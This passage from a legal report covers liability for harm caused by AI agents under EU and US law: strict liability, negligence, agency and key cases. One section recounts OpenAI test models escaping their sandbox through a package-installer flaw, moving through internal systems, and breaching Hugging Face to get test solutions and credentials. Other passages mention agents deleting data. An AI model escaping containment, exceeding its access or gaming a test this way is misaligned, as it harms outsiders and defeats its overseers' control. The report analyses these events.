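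If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court also considers whether it failed at that purpose. A guardrail sold to stop destructive actions seems to qualify. The argument that a guardrail is defective is stronger for a confirmation step written in ordinary code than for a filter, because missing one action wouldn't necessarily make a filter defective.

Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so a company also can't escape liability by arguing that its agent acted unpredictably. It has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew, and it covers the whole period in which the company controlled the product. After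 cases like PocketOS, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have known an agent with broad access might delete data. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether.

### Which losses count

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent turns off a building's heating, and a burst pipe ruins a tenant's furniture | Yes | Damage to property |
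| An agent deletes a person's private photos | Yes | Destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No | Data used for professional purposes |
| An agent books the wrong flight, which costs a traveller €600 | No | Purely financial loss |
| A hiring agent rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity | No | Discrimination does not by itself trigger liability |
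| An agent shows a shopper's address to a stranger | No | Neither does a privacy infringement |

Injury includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised. The directive covers damage to physical property used for both work and private life, such as a laptop, but its recitals exclude data used even partly for work. The directive also ends the old rules' €500 deductible on property damage, as Januschewsky notes, so smaller claims become possible.

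The directive's most important exclusion for agents may be purely financial losses, because people increasingly let agents spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses from an AI agent. The directive wouldn't change that, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money.

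The retailer in the running example can't claim under the directive because it is a company and because its loss is purely financial. A sole trader would count as a natural person but still couldn't claim for a purely financial loss. The retailer has to rely on its contract with the vendor, even if the update clearly broke the approval hold. A shopper whose valid refund the agent refused has also lost only money, and would have to claim from the retailer under contract or consumer law.

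### The deleted photo archive: who can be sued

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Munich buys an agent that tidies the files on her laptop. A German company developed the agent on an American vendor's platform and sells it under its own brand. The platform runs on a model from another American company and is supposed to ask the user before it permanently deletes anything. In 2028 an update breaks this confirmation step, and the agent deletes her only copies of 20,000 family photos. A specialist recovers 17,000 of them for €1,800.

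She can claim compensation from the German company as the manufacturer. A manufacturer is any person or company that develops or produces a product, has someone else do so, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. The German company is liable for the whole agent, including defective components that it chose to build in.

She can also claim from the platform vendor, because the manufacturer of a component is liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The broken confirmation step meets both conditions.

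The model developer is probably a component manufacturer too. The German company's agent reaches the model over the internet, but the directive also treats a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. But the developer is liable only if the model was defective. If the model proposed deleting some likely duplicates and the platform failed to ask her first, the defect was in the platform. If she asked the agent to remove duplicates and the model selected the entire archive, she could argue that the model was defective. The developer could answer that the German company caused the defect through the agent's design, for example by giving the model full access to the laptop and instructing it never to ask questions.

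If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If no responsible EU company can be identified, a shop that sold the product is liable unless it names such a company or its own supplier within a month of being asked. These rules would matter if an American company had sold her the agent directly.

A provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer under the directive, but the directive has no role for a deployer as such.

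### When the deploying firm counts as the manufacturer

A firm that only uses an agent isn't normally a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. The adviser may be liable for mistakes in the letters under the existing rules on professional work, but not as the manufacturer of ChatGPT.

A firm that offers a bought agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. A firm that develops a product for its own use also counts, even if it sells nothing. The retailer that built its refund agent on a vendor's platform is therefore probably a manufacturer, though this matters only if the agent causes damage that the directive covers.

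The remaining possibility is that the firm substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety law already defines a substantial modification for that product, courts use that definition. Otherwise, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
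- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Suppose a property company buys an agent to answer tenants' questions, then connects it to the building's heating controls. The agent turns off the heating in January, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture. Connecting the agent to the heating controls gave it a new purpose and created a new hazard. The platform's ability to connect to other systems doesn't by itself mean the vendor consented to this use. Unless the vendor had foreseen the change in its risk assessment, the property company would probably be liable as a manufacturer.

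The answer would probably be different if the vendor had advertised heating control as a use of the agent and assessed its risks. The property company would then have used the product as the vendor intended, and the tenant's strict liability claim would be against the vendor. A firm should therefore get the vendor's list of foreseen uses in writing before connecting an agent to anything that can injure people or damage their property. A firm that modified the agent can also escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its modification didn't affect.

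### Updates after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. That defence would defeat many claims about agents. In the Munich case, for example, the confirmation step worked when the woman bought the agent. The directive therefore removes the defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company.

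The German company is therefore liable for the faulty update even though the vendor wrote it, because building the agent on the vendor's platform meant accepting the vendor's updates. If the woman had added a plug-in from an unrelated company, the German company wouldn't be liable for its defects just because the agent accepts plug-ins.

A missing update can also lead to liability. The directive doesn't itself oblige companies to provide updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a security hole open can't argue that the danger appeared only after the sale. If an attacker uses the hole to make the agent delete files, the attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The woman's own carelessness can reduce that amount, for example if she ignored an update that would have closed the hole.

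An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, unless the person has already sued. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but a routine update doesn't.

### Evidence and presumptions

The woman knows her photos are gone, but the companies hold the records of the deletion. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company she is suing to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The company may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form she can understand. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from her, such as the instructions she gave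 the agent.

The duty to disclose evidence is a large change in countries where claimants could previously obtain little evidence from the other side. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents, according to Reed Smith.

Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations, although the company can rebut the presumption.

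| What the court must find | What it then presumes | How this might apply to the photos |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds its deletion logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The agent can't keep a log that the law requires |
| The damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use | Defect | She asked the agent to sort the photos, and it deleted them |
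| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this damage | Causal link | A broken confirmation step typically leads to unwanted deletions |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | She would otherwise have to explain how the model works inside |

The last presumption may be the most useful in disputes about a model's behaviour. She doesn't have to prove that the difficulty exists or explain the AI system's characteristics, but she must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. A missing archive with no sign that the agent accessed it wouldn't be enough. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that is less demanding than "excessive" difficulties and that courts may find incompatible with the directive.

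The directive's disclosure rules cover only evidence that the defendant has, and leave evidence held by others to national law. If the German company never received the vendor's logs, it can't hand them over, so the woman has a good reason to sue the vendor as well. The German company also needs a contractual right to those logs, because without them it may be unable to rebut a presumption.

### Who pays in the end

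If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them. The woman could claim the full €1,800 from the German company or from the vendor, though she can't collect it twice. If the German company has gone bankrupt, she can still claim everything from the vendor. If every liable company is insolvent, a member state may provide a compensation scheme, but it doesn't have to.

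The €1,800 may be all she gets. The directive covers the cost of restoring data, and she would have had no such cost if a free backup had existed. The 3,000 photos that nobody could recover may have almost no market value, and compensation for distress depends on national law. German law generally allows it only for harm to a person, not to belongings. If the deletion also breached a duty to keep her personal data secure, she might get more under the GDPR, which can compensate distress.

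A company that has compensated an injured person can seek recourse, which is a claim against another company that shares responsibility. National law determines how they divide the cost. Suppose the same update affects 500 of the German company's customers, who lose €1,800 each, and the company pays them €900,000 in total. The vendor's update caused the whole problem, but the companies' contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, which are €100,000. If the cap applies to recourse, the German company bears €800,000.

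If the 500 customers sue the vendor instead, the vendor must pay them the full €900,000. Article 15 prevents companies from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, so neither the vendor's cap nor a limit in the agent's terms of use affects these claims. The vendor could then try to recover the money from the German company, especially if their contract contains an indemnity like the one OpenAI requires for claims about a customer's application. Without such an indemnity, the customers' choice of whom to sue could determine which company bears most of the loss.

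Under the directive, a manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek recourse from a software component supplier that was a micro or small enterprise, roughly one with fewer than 50 employees, when it marketed the component. The directive has no similar rule for large vendors. The more cautious conclusion is that national contract law decides whether they can obtain such a waiver, since Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, though one could also infer from the missing rule that they can't. Whoever paid compensation could also seek recourse under the directive from the model's developer, but only if the model was defective too.

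### What remains for national fault law

The European Commission had planned a second law for some of the harms that product liability leaves out. It proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directive would have helped people who had to prove fault, but it wouldn't have created strict liability. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output.

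National law still governs most financial losses, losses suffered by businesses, and carelessness by a deploying firm that isn't a manufacturer. The claimant normally has to prove that the firm was careless and that this caused the loss. In Germany, fault-based liability under section 823(1) of the Civil Code exists alongside strict product liability, as IBF Solutions explains. But that section protects interests such as health and property, and generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. A business that loses money through a vendor's faulty agent will therefore usually need a contract with the vendor to recover it.

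Other EU laws give some help to victims of discrimination and privacy breaches. If a rejected job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, equality law requires the employer to prove that there was none. The applicant may still struggle to find those facts when an agent made the decision, and these rules are aimed mainly at the employer rather than the vendor. The GDPR lets people claim compensation when a company breaches its data protection duties.

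The product liability directive may also not cover harm that an agent causes during a developer's internal tests, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In October 2026 Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called for a liability act that covers testing and development. Socialist members also wanted to revive the withdrawn proposal, while Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The AI Act contains no right to damages, so a person harmed by such a test would still have to claim under national law.

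## How courts have divided responsibility between vendor and deploying firm

Where the EU's strict liability rules don't apply, people harmed by an AI agent have to rely on older law. They can hold a company to its own statements, prove it was careless, argue that one party acted as another's legal agent or, in the United States, sue over a defective product. Each route requires different proof, so a failed constraint is stronger evidence for some than for others.

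Four cases come up most often. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian passenger claimed money from the airline after its chatbot gave wrong information. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a job applicant sued a vendor of hiring software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In Germany, two publishing companies sued Google over its AI search summaries, and the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ruled mostly in their favour.

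| Case | Court and date | Defendant | What the court decided | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, 14 February 2024 | Deploying firm | The airline must pay | Final decision |
| Mobley | Federal court in California, 12 July 2024 | Vendor | Some claims may proceed | Continuing in July 2026 |
| Garcia | Federal court in Florida, 20 May 2025 | App company, its founders and Google | Most claims may proceed | Parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
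| Google's AI summaries | Regional court in Munich, 28 May 2026 | Google, which built and ran the AI | Google must stop making certain statements for now | Google said in June that it would appeal |

Of the four cases, only Moffatt is a final decision that a company must pay. In the two American rulings, the judges assumed the claimants' allegations were true and decided only whether they would amount to a valid claim. None of the four cases resolves a dispute among a model developer, a platform vendor and a deploying firm, so any conclusion about such disputes is an inference.

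### A company's own statements

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A page linked from the answer ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the discount.

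The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the company made it carelessly, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that all five were proved and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

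Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the wording about a separate entity to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of the argument. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

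Moffatt didn't have to find out which constraint had failed, because the chatbot's wrong answer was enough to make the airline defend itself. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. It also didn't produce the contract terms it relied on or evidence of the correct fare, and Rivers held both omissions against it. A deploying firm that can't get records from its vendor could easily end up in the same position.

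No vendor took part in Moffatt v. Air Canada. The tribunal's reasoning suggests that even if a supplier's faulty update had caused the chatbot's wrong answer, Air Canada would still have had to pay Moffatt and then try to recover the money under its contract with the supplier. Damages were only C$650.88, but if thousands of passengers made the same claim, a liability cap in that contract could leave the airline with most of the cost. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but a company would struggle to explain why it is responsible for its web pages but not its chatbot.

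The Munich court went further and treated an AI summary as Google's own statement, because the summary made a claim that none of the pages it linked to made. When someone searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, the summary answered yes and described dishonest practices. It had confused the publishers with other companies.

German law lets a victim demand an end to such statements without proving fault. The publishers had to show only that the statements harmed them unlawfully and were attributable to Google. The court reasoned that Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. It also rejected the defence that users could check the linked pages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, but the court awarded no damages.

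The court counted it against Google that the company could have compared the summary with its sources but had not done so, even after the publishers complained on 2 February. A largely similar summary still appeared on 10 February. A deploying firm should therefore act promptly on a complaint about its agent, because after receiving one it can no longer argue that it didn't know about the problem.

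If a chatbot that a retailer bought from a vendor invented a scandal about a competitor, a court applying the Munich reasoning could hold the retailer responsible because it introduced the chatbot and offers it to customers, or the vendor and model developer because they control the algorithms. The competitor would probably sue the retailer first, since the retailer's name is on the website.

The ruling may not last. Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, holding that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker,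 *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). Both rulings can stand because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than a company's reputation, but their views of what a summary is are hard to reconcile.

### Negligence

A negligence claimant must show that a company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The American law firm FKKS thinks negligence may become the dominant type of claim over AI agents because it adapts easily to new facts.

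Suppose an American landlord uses an agent to control a building's heating. The platform is supposed to require a caretaker's approval before the agent turns the heating off, but an update breaks this step. The agent turns off the heating in January, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins $500,000 worth of tenants' belongings.

The tenants could argue that the landlord chose the vendor badly, never tested the approval step, or ignored a temperature alarm. They could also argue that the vendor released the update without testing it. Both arguments can succeed because two companies can be careless about the same constraint.

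Careful companies also have failures, so the broken approval step doesn't prove carelessness. It becomes much stronger evidence if somebody knew about the fault, or if a cheap test would have revealed it. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A company that skips the precaution looks careless if B is less than P × L. If a regular test of the approval step costs $2,000 a year and would prevent a 2% yearly chance of the $500,000 loss, B is $2,000 and P × L is $10,000, so the landlord should have run the test.

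P is the hardest number to estimate. Before the first publicised accidents, a landlord might have reasonably assumed that approval steps hardly ever fail. FKKS expects the standard of care to change quickly. Using a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may look reasonable today but negligent in a few years. A firm should therefore record what it knew and tested when it decided to use the agent, before anyone judges that decision with hindsight.

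The tenants can cite the Florida court's ruling in Garcia if the vendor argues that it owed them nothing because it never dealt with them. The court found no special relationship between the companies and the boy who died. It still held that, on the mother's allegations, the companies owed a duty of care because they had released a product that created a foreseeable risk they could control. A vendor that can update its platform at any time also has considerable control over the risk. However, the ruling was only preliminary and applied Florida law.

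This route is much less useful to the retailer whose refund agent lost €1.2 million. American courts generally don't allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss when the two companies could have allocated the risk by contract, though exceptions vary by state. The retailer would usually have to rely on its warranty, just as it would in Europe.

### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent probably doesn't qualify because it isn't a legal person, but FKKS expects courts to use the same ideas to decide whether the deploying firm authorised what the software did.

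An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed. If the retailer required approval for refunds above €100, the refund agent had no actual authority to grant €150 alone. Apparent authority depends on what the principal's behaviour could reasonably lead an outsider to believe. A shopper who accepts a €150 refund from the agent on the retailer's website has no way of knowing about the limit, so the retailer may have to honour the refund. Someone who tricks the agent into refunding €5,000 on a €50 order could hardly claim to have believed that the retailer allowed it.

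A failed constraint may prove that the vendor broke its promise to the retailer, but it doesn't necessarily free the retailer from responsibility for what its agent told a customer. If the retailer later discovers an unauthorised deal and knowingly keeps the benefit, a court may treat the deal as authorised from the start, which lawyers call ratification.

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it knew nothing about them. Whether a company would be liable for its AI agent in the same way is untested, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he argues, a company could escape responsibility for bad work by replacing its human writers, lawyers or doctors with software.

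His argument is persuasive as applied to customers, who dealt with the deploying firm and chose to trust it. It is less helpful for dividing the cost afterwards between that firm and the vendor. Taken literally, it would make the landlord answer for the vendor's faulty update even if the landlord had tested the approval step the day before.

#### When the vendor is the employer's agent

Agency law can also make the vendor directly liable, and Mobley is the main example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received only rejections, including one less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

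The three federal discrimination statutes in the case apply to employers, and they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if an employer has delegated one of its traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the vendor uses people or software. Lin reasoned that employers could otherwise avoid discrimination law by buying a tool.

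Many vendors would not meet this test. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because its software takes no part in the decision. Workday's software allegedly went beyond applying the employers' criteria mechanically by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

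The court treated the rejections in the middle of the night as a sign that the software had decided without a person. Suppose an employer's contract requires a recruiter to review every rejection, and a platform update disables that constraint. The platform's log would then help an applicant show that the vendor's software was making the decisions. A working review would help the vendor, but perhaps not enough, because the court also counted recommendations as part of the hiring function.

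An applicant may not need to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing intent. She kept the disparate impact claims, which require him to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a disproportionate disadvantage for a protected group. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it screens applicants but doesn't find them for employers.

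Lin has since given preliminary approval for a collective action, which lets other applicants join the age claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law doesn't protect applicants against disparate impact, as two appeals courts had held, but she disagreed, HR Dive reports. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June she allowed nationwide claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

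None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated against anyone. They also don't protect Workday's customers, because an employer that delegates hiring stays responsible for it. Mobley didn't sue the employers, so the court had no reason to decide how they and Workday would share any damages. The agency theory depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it gives a shopper no obvious claim against the vendor of a refund agent.

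### US product liability

In some cases, American product liability law lets a claimant sue a manufacturer or seller without proving carelessness. Rules vary between states, but the claimant generally has to show that the item was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused an injury or damaged other property. The defect can be a flawed design, a departure from the intended design, or a missing warning.

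Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In Garcia, the defendants argued that Character.AI, an app in which users chat with fictional characters, was a service. The court distinguished the app from the ideas expressed in it, and held that the app was a product for the mother's claims about its design, such as that it failed to check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. It relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a pedestrian alleged that the design of Lyft's app had distracted a driver.

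The distinction should make claims about agents easier than claims about chatbots. If an agent switches off a boiler and a pipe bursts, the damage results from an action, and nobody has to decide whether the agent was expressing an idea. The Florida court also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The vendor of the agent that switched off the boiler would have an even weaker free-speech argument.

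A missing constraint fits a design claim well. FKKS suggests that claimants will point to an agent's lack of adequate guardrails or of human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. If the vendor already offers an approval step on its more expensive plan, it can hardly argue that one was infeasible.

A constraint that existed and then broke is closer to a departure from the intended design, and a manufacturer can be liable for such a departure even if it took all possible care. Courts have not settled whether that category covers software bugs. The tenants in the heating example would probably argue both kinds of defect, and also that the vendor failed to warn that updates could disable approvals.

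US federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove carelessness or a defect, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. The claimant can still use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that. In a lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion, the delay that Railway already had on its website would be better evidence than the one it later added to its API.

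#### The company behind the model

Garcia comes closest to the problem of several companies behind one AI system. The mother also sued Google, alleging that the model behind Character.AI began at Google and that Google's cloud computing made the app possible. Under Florida law, a component manufacturer is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially took part in integrating the component into the product and the integration created a defect that caused the harm.

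The court let both this claim and one for aiding the app company's wrongdoing proceed. It distinguished the alleged services from those anyone can buy because Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. By that reasoning, a model developer that sells every customer the same access faces less risk of liability than one whose engineers help a platform vendor build its agent. However, a developer that sells only standard access could still be liable if the model itself was defective.

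The parties settled before a jury could evaluate these claims, so nobody proved what Google had contributed, and the court never had to divide responsibility between Google and the app company.

The deploying firm usually doesn't make or sell the agent it uses. The tenants could therefore sue the vendor over a defective product and the landlord for negligence in the same lawsuit. The vendor would want to show that the landlord had turned off the approval step, and the landlord would want to show that the update had broken it.

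### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it covers the model developer, the platform vendor and the deploying firm.

The law removes one defence but doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much others were at fault.

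In the heating example, the vendor couldn't argue in its defense in California that the agent had turned off the heating on its own initiative. It could argue that the landlord had disabled the approval step, and the landlord could answer that the step was on and the vendor's update broke it. AB 316 therefore encourages companies to blame one another instead of the software, which makes logs more valuable to all of them.

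Suppose the court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the landlord 30%. California law generally lets the tenants collect the full $500,000 in economic losses, such as ruined furniture, from either company. If the landlord pays it all, the landlord can try to recover $350,000 from the vendor, unless the contract between the two companies limits that claim. Each company owes only its own share of the damages for pain and distress.

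FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. According to Brinsa, he believes that supposedly rogue systems did what they were told. This is an official's position rather than a court's finding, and it doesn't divide responsibility between vendor and customer.

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive. A vendor that advertises a guardrail that stops destructive commands, knowing that customers must switch it on themselves, could face FTC action even before an agent does any damage. So could a deploying firm that falsely tells shoppers a person reviews every large refund.

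### When nobody intended the harm

AB 316 doesn't help where the law requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software or to a person who didn't expect the hack.

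The clearest example so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately switched off some of the filters that normally block such work. The models were supposed to stay in a closed test environment. HSF Kramer describes how they got out:

1. The environment had one narrow connection to the outside, a tool for installing software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in it and used it to escape.
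2. They moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to their test.
4. A malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. From there, the intruder collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and that it had learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure.

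A human who did this would probably have committed a crime. But Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. UK law has a similar difficulty, because the basic offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers some reckless conduct and includes "causing an act to be done", which might fit an operator who sets an agent to work. HSF Kramer doubts this is enough if the operator didn't know the agent would attack anyone's computer.

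The intent requirement is met when a company designs its agent to enter somebody else's system. Perplexity's shopping agent Comet logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, FKKS reports, because Amazon was likely to show that the agent had its users' permission but not Amazon's. The injunction was against the agent's supplier even though users had asked for every purchase. The case is now before an appeals court.

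Weil's gap is also narrower in civil law. Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent, arguing that OpenAI switched off filters, relied on a test environment with a weak point, and failed to notice the escape. HSF Kramer expects familiar rules on duty, breach and causation to handle such facts, and thinks any dispute would depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. A victim could still have no claim if the developer took reasonable care and the agent escaped in a way nobody could have foreseen. Some bills in Congress would change that by making developers liable even when they were careful.

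Responsibility would be harder to assign if the firm had bought its agent. Suppose a retailer's refund agent breaks into a courier's system to check whether a parcel arrived. The retailer asked it only to process refunds, the vendor supplied a general platform, and the developer trained a model that persists when it meets an obstacle. Each could plausibly deny intending the break-in. The courier would have to show which of the three was careless, and most of the evidence would be in their logs.

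Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew OpenAI was involved. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he saw "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In late July he asked OpenAI for every record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. Neither demand was a lawsuit, and OpenAI had not agreed to either at that point, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

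The main enforcement action has come from California's attorney general, whose suit against OpenAI over its rogue agents was pending in November. The case could become an important test of what a developer owes outsiders when its containment fails. But OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the court won't have to decide what a platform vendor owes when an agent run by its customer escapes containment.

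## Choosing a rule for who should pay

Courts may take years to decide what a platform vendor owes people harmed by its customers' agents. A legislature could settle this sooner, but it would have to choose among rules that differ in how much care they encourage and how often victims receive compensation.

Economists usually start with Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), which judges a liability rule by its total cost, meaning the harm from accidents plus what people spend to prevent them. If only one company can prevent a harm, it should bear the cost, because it will then pay for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If either of two companies could prevent the harm alone, the cost should fall on the one that can do so more cheaply. But sometimes the total is lowest when both take precautions, and a rule that charges the whole loss to one of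 them gives the other no reason to take any.

### An example in which both companies should take care

In the landlord example, the agent turns off a building's heating in January, causing a pipe to burst and ruin $500,000 worth of tenants' belongings. Suppose the vendor can test its updates for $3,000 a year for this building, and the landlord can install and watch a temperature alarm for $5,000 a year. The probabilities in the table are invented.

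| Who takes care | Yearly chance of the accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Landlord only | 2.4% | $12,000 | $5,000 | $17,000 |
| Vendor only | 2% | $10,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| Both | 0.4% | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |

The total is lowest when both the vendor and the landlord take care. If the law always makes the vendor alone pay, the vendor tests its updates, but the landlord saves $5,000 by not buying the alarm, and the total is $13,000. If the law always makes the landlord alone pay, the landlord buys the alarm, but the vendor stops testing, and the total is $17,000.

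Splitting every loss equally doesn't solve the problem. Once the vendor tests, the alarm prevents another $8,000 of expected harm a year. The landlord would save only half of that, $4,000, so it still wouldn't spend $5,000 on the alarm.

Two other rules lead both companies to take care. The first is negligence. Under it, a landlord that skips the alarm while the vendor tests would expect to pay $10,000 a year, so it buys the alarm, and the vendor has a similar reason to test. The second rule makes the vendor strictly liable to the tenants but lets it recover the money from a careless landlord. The total is $10,000 under either rule. The tenants bear the remaining $2,000 of expected harm under negligence, because nobody was careless, while the vendor bears it under strict liability.

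That difference also affects how many agents companies use. Under negligence, a vendor's price leaves out the cost of the remaining accidents. A vendor that must pay for them will include that cost in its price, and a landlord who would barely benefit from a heating agent may decide against one.

All of this assumes that courts can recognise reasonable care, that companies know the probabilities, and that everyone can pay what they owe. The arguments over AI agents are mostly about which of these assumptions fails.

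### Strict liability for developers

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The best argument for strict liability is that injured people wouldn't need to find out what happened inside a company they have never dealt with. It would also give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of yet. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that the legal scholar David Vladeck goes further, arguing that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate these losses.

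But "developer" could mean the wrong company. In the heating example, the vendor's update broke the approval step, and the company that trained the model could have done little about it. If that company had to pay for every accident involving its model, it would charge all its customers more, including the careful ones, and neither the vendor nor the landlord would have a reason to improve. It makes more sense to hold each company strictly liable for defects in what it supplied, as the EU's product liability directive does. The platform vendor would then be liable for defects in the approval step, and the model developer for defects in the model.

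### Negligence

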